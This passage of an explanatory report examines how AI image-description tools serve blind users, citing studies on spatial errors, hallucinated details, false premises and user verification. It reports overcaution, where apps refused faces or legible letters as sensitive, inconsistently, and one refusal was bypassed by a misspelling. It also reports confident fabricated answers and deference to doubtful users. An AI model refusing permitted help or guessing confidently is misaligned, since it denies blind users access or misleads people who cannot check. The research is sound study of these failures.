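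Wu and colleagues also had models rebuild whole scenes by giving the position and size of each object in metres. For relative layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 81.4%, compared with 65.0% for the older GPT-5.5. For actual scale and placement, it scored 58.7%, compared with 28.6%. The newer model measures a good deal better on this test, but its measurements are still weaker than its relative layout.

Errors in measurement matter most when someone has to walk. The same researchers asked models to plan a path across a room without hitting anything, ending within a metre of a target. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time from pictures alone and 97.1% with an accurate map of the objects. It could plan a route but could not locate the furniture precisely from pictures, which is a good reason for tools to take positions from map data when they have it.

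*S-Mind* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines why models have trouble with other viewpoints. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small decoder that reads positions from a model's internal states, on versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. When they rotated the decoded scene to the new viewpoint, it gave the correct relation between two objects 95% of the time. When they read the relation from the new viewpoint directly, without rotating the scene, it was correct only 33% of the time at the model's first mention of the objects and 47% at the last. The model represented the layout correctly but mostly from the camera's viewpoint, so "to the right" can be correct for the camera but wrong for a pedestrian.

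*Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) reports a related result for another small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Removing the picture cut the model's accuracy on questions from the camera's viewpoint by 14.8%. Its accuracy on questions from other viewpoints rose slightly, so it seems to have got nothing useful from the picture for those questions.

The largest models may not fail for the same reason. On ViewSpatial, a benchmark of perspective-taking, Fu and colleagues measured scores of 57% for GPT-6 Astra and 56% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra did slightly better on questions from a person's viewpoint (61%) than on questions from the camera's (53%), so switching viewpoint cannot be its only difficulty. Both models scored about 84% on MindCube-Tiny, which also requires combining views of a scene.

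These tests probably overstate how well the models would describe photos for blind users. In Wu and colleagues' reconstruction task, for example, the prompt marked each object with a box and a name, so the model did not have to find the objects itself. A blind person's photo may cut off the object or leave it out.

### The trouble with exact answers

A tool could avoid many of these errors by being vague. "There is a door somewhere ahead" is rarely wrong, but it leaves the user to search for the door. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), the psychologist Yaniv and the statistician Foster point out that coarse estimates are more likely to be accurate than fine ones, but less informative. They examined this trade-off in three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. In a second paper (1997), they argue that we should judge an estimate as communication between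 the person who gives it and the person who has to use it to make a decision.

Suppose a model estimates that a door is 12 metres down a corridor. Its errors follow a bell curve, and about two-thirds of them are smaller than 20%. It could word its answer in several ways.

| Wording | Chance that it is right | Length of wall to search |
|---|---:|---:|
| "12 metres", to the nearest metre | 17% | 1 metre |
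| "Between 10 and 15 metres" | 69% | 5 metres |
| "Between 5 and 20 metres" | Over 99% | 15 metres |

These figures are invented, but the size of the errors is realistic. Wu and colleagues scored depth estimates by averaging the shares that fell within 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the true depth. Errors like those in the example would score about 55%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%.

The table leaves out how precise the answer sounds. "12 metres" may seem like a measurement, while "between 10 and 15" is plainly an estimate. Lewis (2023) argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that forecasting a 12% chance of a famine can imply that the forecaster is accurate to the nearest percent, even if the figure is a guess. Lewis's point is an argument, not an experimental result, but it seems plausible for distances too. A sighted listener would glance down the corridor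 and see that 12 metres was only roughly right, but a blind listener may take the figure as exact and start feeling for the door after 12 metres, when it was at ten.

People also give overly exact answers. When Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let participants choose how precisely to answer questions from memory, participants often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, especially when they knew little, apparently because a vague answer felt too uninformative. A "don't know" option let them avoid giving either kind of answer. Neither Ackerman and Goldsmith nor Yaniv and Foster tested blind users, so we don't know how people who depend on descriptions would weigh precision against accuracy.

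The two apps in the user studies handled measurements in opposite ways. Be My AI tended to avoid estimating them. When one participant asked how deep the snow was "if you were to guess", the app still gave no figure, although a rough one might have helped him choose his shoes. ChatGPT's live video did give distances, but it told people who were going the wrong way that they had "just a few steps" to go.

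Developers may train models to give exact distances and directions without checking that they are right. *Small yet Assistive* (2026) describes how researchers trained a small model for people with low vision and counted how often its descriptions contained certain kinds of words. Coverage of distances rose from 45% in the original model to 100% in the final version, and coverage of directions rose from 29% to 100%. A description that places a chair "three metres to your left" gets full marks on this measure even if the chair is five metres to the right. Human evaluators rated the model's spatial precision 4.5 out of 5, but its accuracy on hazards only 3.5.

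Clock directions have the same problem as distances. Many blind users prefer them to left and right because they are more precise, but GPT-6 Astra was right on only about half of Wu and colleagues' questions with eight possible directions, and a clock face has twelve. The model scored 95% on left and right, though the two scores are only loosely comparable because the eight-direction questions also involved several pictures. The gap still suggests that models make many more mistakes at the level of detail these users want.

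Naming the frame of reference avoids this trade-off. "To the right of a car heading north" is no more likely to be wrong than "to the right", and it lets the woman on the east pavement work out that the stop is on her left.

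## Why do models say more than the image shows, and what should they do instead?

Besides misjudging distances to things in the picture, models make *unsupported assumptions*, which are claims about a place, a person or the user that the picture gives no evidence for. For example, a model may describe a pedestrian signal at a junction that has none. Some of these claims are true, which makes the false ones harder to notice.

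A multimodal model writes its description one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it predicts what is likely to come next from the picture, the question, the words so far and the patterns it learned from many other pictures and texts. A sharp photo of a large label largely determines the answer. If the photo is blurred or doesn't contain what the user asked about, the answer can come mostly from the learned patterns, and it will be just as fluent.

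### What a scene usually contains

*I look at it as the king of knowledge* (Adnin and Das, 2024) reports interviews with 19 blind people, held between January and March 2024, about chatbots and Be My AI. The researchers sent participants a photo of a man walking with a dog. Be My AI described the animal as a guide dog and put the cane and the leash in the wrong hands. "Guide dog" is a reasonable guess because the man holds a white cane, but the dog wears no harness and nothing else in the photo shows what it does. The app stated the dog's job in the same way as the colour of its collar, so a listener could not tell which was an inference.

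Models also misidentify rare objects for a similar reason. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou et al., 2025) tested seven models on videos that BLV people had recorded at home. The models scored 52% to 70% on everyday objects such as remote controls, but only 21% to 44% on assistive ones such as braille displays. One model mistook a liquid level indicator, which signals to a blind person that a cup is nearly full, for a measuring cup. The researchers think the gap may exist because assistive objects seldom appear in training data.

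Models sometimes describe details that the image does not show. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people VisionPal, an app that ran on GPT-4o, for two weeks in late 2024. About 22% of its answers to follow-up questions contained false information. One man photographed his printer and asked how to explain changing the black ink cartridge "to a blind person". The answer mentioned braille markings that the printer did not have. The word "blind" in his question probably made the model more likely to mention braille.

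Relying on expectations makes a model right more often on average. Suppose 95 of every 100 downtown junctions have pedestrian signals, and a model reports signals whenever a photo doesn't clearly show whether there are any. It will be right 95% of the time. But a blind person who knows the city already expects signals at most junctions, so these correct reports tell her nothing new. She needs the description for the other five junctions, where it is always wrong. A model can therefore score well on accuracy while making many claims that the listener could have made without the photo. The "quiet residential area" in SceneScout's descriptions may have been such a claim.

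### Questions that do not fit the scene

A blind person's question can contain a mistake about the scene because the person cannot look first. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 761 first-person videos to test how well models assist blind people. Visually impaired people had posted 530 of the videos online, and the researchers staged the other 231. In one video, a person standing on a fixed staircase asks, "Why isn't this escalator moving? Is there a power outage?"

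Two open models accepted the premise. InternVL3.5-8B suggested a malfunction or maintenance, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B suggested that the escalator was temporarily out of service and advised checking with station staff. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both replied that the person was on fixed stairs. But they also mentioned escalators on both sides, whereas in the reference answer the available escalator is on the right. GPT-5 told the user to turn either way and feel for a handrail. Someone who turned left might have reached an escalator that was closed or running towards them.

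The researchers conclude that commercial models resist false premises much better than open ones. They support this with examples but give no error rate for mismatched questions. Across all the benchmark's questions, GPT-5 scored 62.9 out of 100 and the best open model scored 39.5. GPT-5 graded the answers, which could have inflated its own score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.8) and GPT-4o (56.6) also beat the open models by a wide margin.

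Karamolegkou, Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen, and their colleagues measured the problem more directly in the study behind the sciencenews.dk article about the woman who picked the wrong box. They first surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, who often mentioned that they struggled to verify what AI told them. They then tested 12 open models on tasks chosen to match the survey answers.

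For one of these tasks, the researchers wrote 882 questions about 98 videos by BLV people. Descriptive questions asked about an object's colour, shape or number, and spatial questions asked where it was. A third group asked about things the video did not show, and the correct response was that the video did not contain enough information. The paper calls these questions "adversarial", although a blind user could easily ask them in good faith. One was "What does this parcel say?", and a model answered "Amazon". Another language model graded the answers, and the table gives each model's score out of 100.

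| Model | Descriptive | Spatial | Unanswerable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-Video | 78.2 | 63.4 | 7.7 |
| VideoChat-Flash | 72.4 | 64.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 71.9 | 58.5 | 12.6 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 17.7 |
| InternVL2.5 | 67.7 | 59.4 | 9.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 61.4 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 56.0 | 49.7 | 13.4 |

LLaVA-Video scored highest on descriptive questions but lowest on unanswerable ones, where MiniCPM-V-2.6 scored more than twice as high. A developer who compared only their averages over the three columns would miss this difference, because the averages are almost the same, at 49.8 for LLaVA-Video and 49.9 for MiniCPM-V-2.6.

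The researchers also tried telling the models to express uncertainty when necessary. This helped some models a little with unanswerable questions. Others began to express uncertainty about questions that could be answered from the video, so a listener could learn little from their hedging.

Søgaard told sciencenews.dk that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". The scores in the table show that models gave definite answers where they should have given none, but the scores don't measure how confident the wording was. All seven models are also small and date from early 2025 or before. The escalator example suggests that large commercial models handle false premises better, but one example can't show how much better.

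### Photos that cannot be read

In the VisionPal study, GPT-4o gave confident answers even when the text in a photo was illegible. Labels and letters follow conventions, such as a dose and frequency on a medicine or a cooking time on a ready meal, so a model can produce plausible text for them without reading much. Some of VisionPal's errors were small changes to these details, such as 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

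*When Help Makes Things Up* (SmarterArticles, 2026) quotes a less subtle case from a 2026 report by the American Foundation for the Blind. A survey participant asked an AI tool how to use a medicine and heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The medicine was a tube of skin ointment or something similar. The participant noticed the error because a tube doesn't hold tablets, but the same instruction would have sounded normal for a bottle of pills. We don't know whether the photo was blurred or the model misread a clear one.

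Another *VIABench* video shows a washing machine across the room. The user asks how many minutes are left, and the reference answer is to move the camera closer. GPT-5 replied that it could not read the display from that angle and explained how to move the phone. Gemini 2.5 Pro incorrectly answered that 25 minutes remained. Gemini's answer was shorter and addressed the question directly, so a user who could not check it might well have preferred it.

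The benchmark also tests whether a model warns people about camera problems without being asked. When something partly covered the lens, GPT-5 scored 25.7 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.1. They did better when the camera pointed at the sky or the picture was overexposed, scoring 42.9 and 63.6. The scores depend on timing as well as wording, and GPT-5 and Gemini saw one frame at a time, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model missed the problem.

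Be My AI can ask for another photo, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that it offered little or no guidance on aiming the camera. Without such guidance, people may misjudge why an answer was bad. In *From Practice to Perception*, a set of slides on the 2024 interviews, Das reports that blind users tended to blame their own prompts or pictures. One thought Be My AI had confused the man's hands because the photo had not uploaded correctly.

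### Why guessing pays

The way developers train and test a model affects how often it guesses. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that one common training method encourages guessing: reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. People tend to dislike "I am unsure", and a judge who doesn't check the picture carefully may prefer a plausible answer to one that leaves out what the model can't tell. The same researchers suggest that developers of older captioning systems discouraged extra detail by scoring each caption on its overlap with an ideal one, since any addition could lower the score.

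This explanation seems plausible, but the researchers did not examine how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. They also point out that blind people have had little part in training these models. Adding blind judges would help with tone and relevance but not necessarily with accuracy, because they could not catch false details by looking.

Tests can reward models for guessing. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each about a different photo, and 40 of the photos are too blurred for the question to be answered. Two models answer all 60 questions about the clear photos correctly. For the other 40, the first model declines to answer, while the second gives its likeliest answer each time and happens to be right on ten. If each correct answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, the second model scores 70 and the first scores 60, even though the second gave 30 wrong answers.

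Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument about language models in general in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the test's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

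which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer costs three points. The model that guessed would finish with 70 − 90 = −20 points, and the one that declined would keep its 60.

With a threshold, developers can also treat questions differently. A wrong answer about a dose may deserve a far larger penalty than one about the colour of a shirt. Someone has to choose these penalties, and a sighted developer may underestimate how much a small error harms a person who won't notice it.

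OpenAI and Anthropic already discourage confident guessing in the published rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before, so it doesn't settle when a model should stop guessing. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to be calibrated and open about their confidence. It also treats needless caveats and refusals over unlikely harms as failures. Only tests can show whether the models follow these rules when, for example, a label is blurred.

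### Assumptions about the user

Some unsupported assumptions are about what the person holding the phone can do, what they want or who they are. A better camera would not prevent these assumptions, because it would not supply the missing evidence about the user.

The most basic error is giving instructions that require sight. Participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of where blind people look for computer help, told AI tools that they were blind and still got directions such as "click the green button". In the washing-machine video, the two open models replied that the control panel showed the remaining time, which did not help someone who could not see it. When blind users need help finding an object, models sometimes tell them to "pick it up" without describing where it is.

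Models also give answers that don't fit the purpose of the question. Liu, Yang and colleagues point out that when a blind pedestrian asks whether there is tactile paving nearby, "yes" is correct but a poor answer, because the person almost certainly wants to know where it is. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, October 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study which found that Be My AI often gives lengthy answers instead of the specific information blind users need. This is very probably the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, most of whom work at Maryland.

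In that study, Be My AI's replies were typically more than ten times as long as what participants had typed or dictated. Conversations averaged three turns, though one lasted 21. The researchers showed participants how to state a purpose, such as telling the app that they only wanted to find the soup box and not hear about other items. Be My AI did not save these preferences, so users had to repeat them in later conversations. Long replies are tiring, and someone looking for soup does not need a guess about the brand of cereal next to it.

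Assumptions about identity can be insulting even when no fact is wrong. Das's slides list AI responses that called a blind person courageous or resilient, and one that said, "I'm sorry, you're blind." A VisionPal user called the phrase "warm setting" manipulative because she did not think an app should tell her how to feel. Her complaint was about tone, but "warm" is also a judgement she could not check against the picture.

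### What a supported answer looks like

A model can often avoid an unsupported claim without refusing to answer. It can state what is visible before what it infers, give the evidence for an inference, ask for another photo or, if nothing else works, abstain. The table applies these options to cases from the studies. The wording in the last column is illustrative, not output from the tools.

| Situation | Unsupported answer | Supported answer |
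|---|---|---|
| A man with a white cane and a dog without a harness | "A man with a guide dog" | "A man with a white cane and a dog on a leash. It could be a guide dog, but I see no harness." |
| A user on a staircase asks why the escalator has stopped | "It may be out of service" | "These are fixed stairs. There is an escalator on your right." |
| A washing machine is too far away to read | "25 minutes remaining" | "I can't read the display. Move the phone closer to the machine." |
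| A user asks whether cheese is mouldy | "No visible mould" | "I see none on the side facing the camera. Turn it over and take another photo." |

The cheese example comes from the VisionPal study, in which the app reported no visible blue mould and a friend of the user then found some. We don't know whether the mould was visible in the photo. If it was, the model misread the photo, and the answer in the last column would be wrong too. Naming the evidence behind an answer doesn't correct a misreading, but the user can learn from it how little of the cheese the answer covers.

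These options suit different problems. Separating observation from inference helps with typical scenes, and a new photo helps when the first one is dark or badly aimed. More photos would not show whether a street is quiet. In that case the model should explain what kind of evidence is missing, so that the user doesn't waste time taking them.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose nine behaviours that make up a "visual assistant" skill. They distinguish this skill from captioning, which GPT-4o already did well. Nearly 92% of VisionPal's initial descriptions contained no hallucinations.

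| Behaviour | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Neutral factual communication | Give facts and leave out emotional language unless the user asks for it |
| Adaptive communication protocols | Agree early on how much detail and what vocabulary the user prefers |
| Goal-oriented collaboration | Find out the user's goal, confirm it and keep to what is relevant |
| Content quality guidance | Explain how to improve the picture in terms that a blind person can follow |
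| Comprehensive information provision | Interpret every relevant element as well as possible, with caveats, and not omit uncertain ones |
| Contextual self-awareness | Supplement the user's other senses and adapt to their abilities and situation |
| Privacy protection | Warn about private details in the picture and help the user to reframe it |
| Transparent uncertainty handling | State how confident the answer is and what limits it |
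| Graceful hand-off | Direct the user to a person or another source when the assistant lacks the expertise |

The researchers based seven of these behaviours on their own findings, mostly combined with earlier work, and the other two, privacy protection and graceful hand-off, on earlier work alone. They did not build and test an assistant with the nine behaviours, so the list is a proposal about what would help.

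Their sample answers show that these behaviours are hard to get right. In the example for uncertainty, the assistant says it is moderately confident that some fruit is ripe and suggests checking the softness and smell, which a blind person can do immediately. In the example for comprehensive information, it describes what appears to be a chocolate cake and tells the user to check the nutritional label for allergens. A blind person often can't read that label, which may be why they opened the app. A caveat like this makes the answer more accurate, but the user may still be unable to read the label. The assistant could offer to read it instead.

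In another sample, the model describes the user as eating pizza, then switches to a listening mode so that the user doesn't have to press a button. Some people would find this convenient, but it assumes the user wants it, and others may not want a microphone to turn on automatically while they eat. Asking once and remembering the answer would avoid this assumption.

### When caution also denies access

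A model that says less may leave blind people with less information. A sighted person looking at a photo of a party can infer the mood and the occasion, but a blind user whose assistant lists only eleven people, a table and some paper hats has to work out from the list that it is a party. One VisionPal user asked what type of event a photo seemed to capture, and the app correctly inferred a holiday or festive gathering. Another, an artist, wanted to know whether his clay pieces looked functional or realistic. He needed an interpretation, so a strictly factual description would have been useless to him.

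Outright refusals take more away from users. At one point, Be My AI stopped describing pictures containing people's faces, for privacy reasons. According to Das, this cut blind users off from pictures of their close friends and family, which sighted people can look at freely. Two VisionPal participants learned about their own appearance without difficulty, but a third could not get answers about gender or eye color. She wanted at least a best-effort estimate with a caveat.

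VisionPal also refused the wrong questions. It declined 59 questions, of which 28 asked it to read text, mostly because GPT-4o classified the content as sensitive. It did not decline when text was illegible, so it could refuse to read a legible letter but invent an answer about an illegible one. The refusals were also inconsistent. The app read out a letter with one man's salary details but would not read similar personal details for another. A third man got past a refusal by accident when his request contained a misspelling.

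Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that such safety decisions create artificial barriers, since the alternative is often to show a private letter to a sighted person. This seems right for a user's own mail. Describing a stranger's face is a harder case because the stranger's interests matter too, but refusing to describe a user's brother at his wedding does little to protect strangers.

Refusing for privacy and abstaining for lack of evidence are separate policies, so a developer can make a model refuse less and abstain more. Privacy measures can also be narrower than refusal. Stony Brook Medicine's *Can AI Assistants Protect the Privacy of Blind and Low-Vision Users?* (2025) describes FiG-Priv, a system that hides only high-risk details such as account numbers and Social Security digits. A user could then ask how much a bill is without exposing the account number on it. This wouldn't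 help someone who needs the account number itself.

Another reply is that a model can be cautious and still offer the inference. "Paper hats, a cake and people laughing, so probably a birthday" gives the listener both the conclusion and the reasons for it. Users differ in how much they like such wording, and it may lower their trust in correct answers as well as wrong ones. It also doesn't suit every question. If a model can't tell whether a label reads 100 or 200 mg, it should ask for a sharper photo rather than answer "probably 100".

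Reasons and caveats take time to hear, and many users already found Be My AI's replies too long. A description that included evidence for every claim would be too tedious to listen to. The assistant could give a short answer first and provide evidence only when asked, but users who don't suspect a mistake won't ask. The first answer therefore needs to include a brief reason for any inference that could change what the user does, but not for minor details such as the colour of a tablecloth.

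## How do people check a description without sight?

A user who suspects a mistake needs something to compare the description with. Two interview studies give the fullest account of what blind people use. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States in September and October 2023, 25 of them totally blind or with only light perception. They asked each person for examples of app output the person was sure of, unsure of and doubted. All 26 used Seeing AI, but only seven had tried Be My AI, so most of their examples come from older tools that read text or name objects. For *Everyday Uncertainty* (2025), Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues interviewed 20 blind screen-reader users between April and September 2024, and 19 of them discussed Be My AI. The researchers also studied logs kept by a blind team member.

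Neither study measured how often a check caught an error. The interviewees could describe mistakes they had found, but not the ones they had missed.

### Touch, sound and background knowledge

The quickest checks use the other senses. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees shakes cans because beans and corn sound different. Another heard that a package was possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but felt the cellophane and knew it was corn on the cob. Touch can even help identify a colour. When Seeing AI described a dress shirt as light blue, its owner was fairly sure from the material that it was the lavender one. This worked only because the owner remembered each shirt's fabric.

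Touch can't distinguish items that differ only in what is printed on them. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, sent 15 groceries to the homes of 12 blind people, including Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, which feel alike. Participants knew which items they had. They photographed each one, heard a label from a simple recognition app and judged whether it was right. The app was right 76% of the time, and participants noticed only about half of its mistakes. They did no better when they repeated the task with the same objects. They rarely rejected correct labels, doing so less than once per person in 30 tries. The app was much cruder than today's models. But participants were holding the objects and knew they were looking for errors, so people probably miss a larger share of equally subtle errors in daily life.

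People also photograph things because they don't want to touch them. Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, gave 16 blind and low-vision people a description app for two weeks and analysed 316 of their diary entries. The app used a Microsoft image model that predates the conversational tools. One woman photographed a row of wine bottles in a shop so that she wouldn't knock them over. A man photographed a hotel bed to find out whether his roommate was asleep in it. He could have checked the app's answer by feeling the bed, but he was using the app to avoid doing that.

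Background knowledge helps users catch errors that make no sense. Users who hear a web address ending in "dot corn" know that the app has misread "com". A regular at a bar dismissed Be My AI's description of the shelves because it included brands that the bar didn't sell. But such knowledge doesn't help when the error is plausible. Seeing AI read "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of 1 October, when the deadline was 10 January. Both dates were reasonable, so a user who didn't already know the deadline would have had no reason to check.

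It can also lead people to doubt a correct description. Be My AI told a teacher that there was a vending machine in a staff room, which seemed odd because the teacher had worked in several schools and never come across one in a staff room. A colleague confirmed that it was there. With nobody to ask, the teacher might have dismissed the description because it was surprising, even though users most need descriptions for things they don't expect.

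Dey and colleagues found that checking was easiest for people who already knew something about the subject. One interviewee used their own expertise to catch a wrong measurement that the system hadn't warned them about. The researchers conclude that checking is hardest where people most need help, since people often ask because they have no other information. This conclusion is based on interviews, but it seems right for any check that depends on knowing part of the answer.

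Some checks work even when the user doesn't already know the right answer. The same teacher asked Be My AI to read the extension number on an office phone, then dialled it to see if the phone would ring, but reached the school counsellor instead. The check worked because a wrong number had an immediate, harmless result that the teacher could hear. Few descriptions can be tested this easily and safely. Eating a sauce to check a description of its allergens, for example, could be dangerous.

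### Another photo, or the same question again

One of the six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) usually takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes an answer, such as "bottle", after hearing it three times. Taking several pictures is a good way to catch errors caused by glare, blur or a thumb over the lens, because these tend to change from one picture to the next.

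Taking more photos is much less effective against errors that come from the model. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees owned a T-shirt with a picture of an Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian tradition, and Seeing AI described the crowned woman as an animal. If the model's training data included few such pictures, it could have made the same mistake with three more photos. Users may still try another photo first, because people in both studies suspected their own photography when an answer was wrong.

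Asking again about the same photo changes even less. The blind researcher on Tang and colleagues' team asked Be My AI about a radiator's control panel, then switched buttons on and off and reworded his questions to see whether the descriptions changed. He learned that many details were wrong only when his partner looked at the panel. Be My AI had, for instance, described the power button as green when it had no light. To test the descriptions by changing the scene, he needed to know what each button should look like when on or off. This method would work better with a lamp, because the user can feel the position of the switch and knows whether the light should be on.

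Challenging an answer can produce a correction, an apology or the same mistake. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees described asking whether a shirt was really red and being told that, on a closer look, it was maroon. A user in Alharbi and colleagues' study asked Be My AI whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was a white cane, but Be My AI still called it a hiking pole. When the teacher told Be My AI that the phone extension was wrong, it apologised, but the teacher already knew about the error from dialling the number. A user who didn't know the truth could learn little from these replies. A model may change a correct answer because the user sounds doubtful, or repeat a wrong one because it misread the photo the same way twice.

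A narrower question can be a more useful check. In *ADCanvas* (2026), a study of a tool for writing audio descriptions of videos, a blind user asked how a cake was baked and was told it was in a microwave. The draft script had not mentioned a microwave, so he asked whether one appeared in that part of the video, and was told it did not. His second question separated a claim about the story from a claim about what was on screen, which matters to someone describing the picture. But both answers came from the same system, which gave some false information in 4 of 68 answers to questions about the videos.

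### A second app

When two apps disagree, the user knows something is wrong but not which app to believe. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees photographed a room, and one app described an object as a clock while another called it a hat. The interviewee wondered whether it was either. Sometimes the second app can't do the task at all. One user at a grill realised Be My AI had listed the buttons in the wrong order, but Seeing AI couldn't help because the buttons had symbols instead of text.

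Agreement between two apps reassures people more than it should. Suppose two apps read the same 100 labels and each gets 20 wrong. Suppose also that when both misread a label, they give the same wrong answer half the time. The last row is an exception, because both apps run on the same model and always give the same answer.

| How the errors overlap | Both right | Same wrong answer | Share of matching answers that are wrong |
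|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrelated, so both misread 4 labels | 64 | 2 | 3% |
| Mostly the same, so both misread 16 labels | 76 | 8 | 10% |
| Identical | 80 | 20 | 20% |

If the apps' errors are unrelated, agreement cuts the risk of error from 20% to 3%. If the errors mostly fall on the same labels, agreement only halves the risk, and if both apps run on the same model, it doesn't reduce the risk at all. Disagreement becomes less useful too. In the second row, the apps disagree about 16 labels, and neither app is right about eight of them.

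These numbers are invented, but research on models suggests that the first row is too optimistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, their answers would have matched a third of the time by chance. The models' answers agreed substantially, and one pair of closely related Meta models matched 97% of the time. Models from the same company tended to agree more on errors, as did more accurate models. So although better models make fewer mistakes, a second model may catch a smaller share of them. The tests did not involve describing photos for blind people, so the figures may differ for description apps.

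Models that take images also share some of their mistakes. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measured how much models' answers depended on the picture, for example by blurring part of it. In the three pairs of models it examines most closely, two of which combine different model families, both models were most often wrong on questions where neither relied much on the picture. This fits the problem of typical scenes. Two models that associate downtown junctions with pedestrian signals can both report signals that aren't there, and their agreement will sound to the user like independent confirmation.

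Users often can't tell whether two apps run on the same model. Picture Smart AI, a feature of the JAWS screen reader, makes this clearer by giving separate descriptions from Claude and ChatGPT. Software can also compare different models' descriptions automatically, but it too can miss errors that the models share.

A source that works differently from the AI is a better check than a second model. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees scans the barcode first, and if it comes up as beans, checks that the AI also describes the can as beans. The scanner looks up a number instead of interpreting a picture, so it is unlikely to make the same mistake as the AI. But it doesn't give the can's expiry date, and it works only if the product is in the database. One shopper at a Mexican grocery spent about six minutes finding the barcode on an imported product, and Seeing AI could not recognise it.

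### Sighted people

A sighted person can catch errors that all of these checks miss, as the partner did with the radiator. Sighted people can also help users learn where a tool tends to fail. One interviewee in Alharbi and colleagues' study compared results with a partner and concluded that text recognition worked poorly on colourful packaging.

But people make mistakes too, sometimes the same ones as AI. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees recounted an online post about a photo that AI had described as showing someone's hands on a braille book. A trained Aira interpreter agreed. When the post's writer shared the photo with a group, it turned out to look more like a sheet of candy buttons, small sweets stuck to paper in rows. We don't know whether the interpreter heard the AI's description before looking, but a person who has just heard "braille book" may well see braille. An open question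 such as "What colour is my shirt?" is a safer check than "My shirt is blue, isn't it?" because the other person can't answer it just by agreeing.

Tang and colleagues think "checking" is too narrow a word for much of what their interviewees did. Many treated every description, including those from people, as one interpretation, and kept revising their understanding as they heard more. One asked her mother about colours, her father about cars and an artist friend about art. This makes sense for a painting or the look of a room, where several accounts can all be fair, but less sense for an expiry date, which has one right answer. A user who gets three different readings of the date still doesn't know whether to eat the food.

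### Testing on familiar ground

Checking each description can be slow, so many people test the app in advance on things they know. Participants in a study by Gonzalez and colleagues compared descriptions of their homes, neighbourhoods and local shops with what they knew from touch, remaining sight, experience or earlier help from sighted people. The researchers call these familiar places a "practice ground of visual landscapes". Of the study's 316 entries, 38 (12%) were photos taken as tests. One man photographed his kitchen sink and was disappointed that the app missed the dishes and silverware. Another photographed his bedroom window from several distances to learn how far away to stand. Participants may have run some of these tests only because the study required at least one photo a day.

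Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees gave newcomers similar advice: play with the app, find out what it does well, and start where a wrong answer would do no harm. The difficulty is that a few successes show very little. Suppose a woman tests an app on ten things in her home and it gets all ten right. If the app's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. To find the highest error rate that she can't rule out at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

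(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

An app that gets 26% of answers wrong will therefore still pass her test one time in twenty. If she checks 30 answers and all are correct, the upper limit on the error rate falls to about 10%. For larger numbers of checks, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same limit. The SceneScout user who withheld full marks because the sample was too small had good reason. If each sentence independently had a 22% chance of being faulty, as in the rough count of SceneScout's errors, about one user in twelve would hear no faults in the first ten sentences.

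These limits hold only if she notices every error. Hong and Kacorri's participants noticed about half, even while holding the objects. The last column shows the limits if she also notices about half.

| Checks with no error noticed | Highest error rate if she notices every error | Highest error rate if she notices half |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 30 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |

The checks also have to be independent. Ten photos of the same kitchen share a lamp and many objects, so she learns less from them than from ten photos of different rooms.

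Most importantly, the places where she needs the app have to resemble the places where she tested it. In the diary study, 78% of the photos came from living spaces. A good record there is some evidence of how the app will do with the next tin in the cupboard, but little evidence of how it will do at a junction in another city, where the distances are longer and the light is different. Even at home, 30 correct readings of large, flat labels don't show that the app can read small print on a curved jar. She would need a separate set of tests for each kind of task, and might have to start again when the developer changes the model. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees experimented constantly with her tools and still wasn't sure that what she had learned would stay true, because the models seemed to change almost daily.

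### What checking costs

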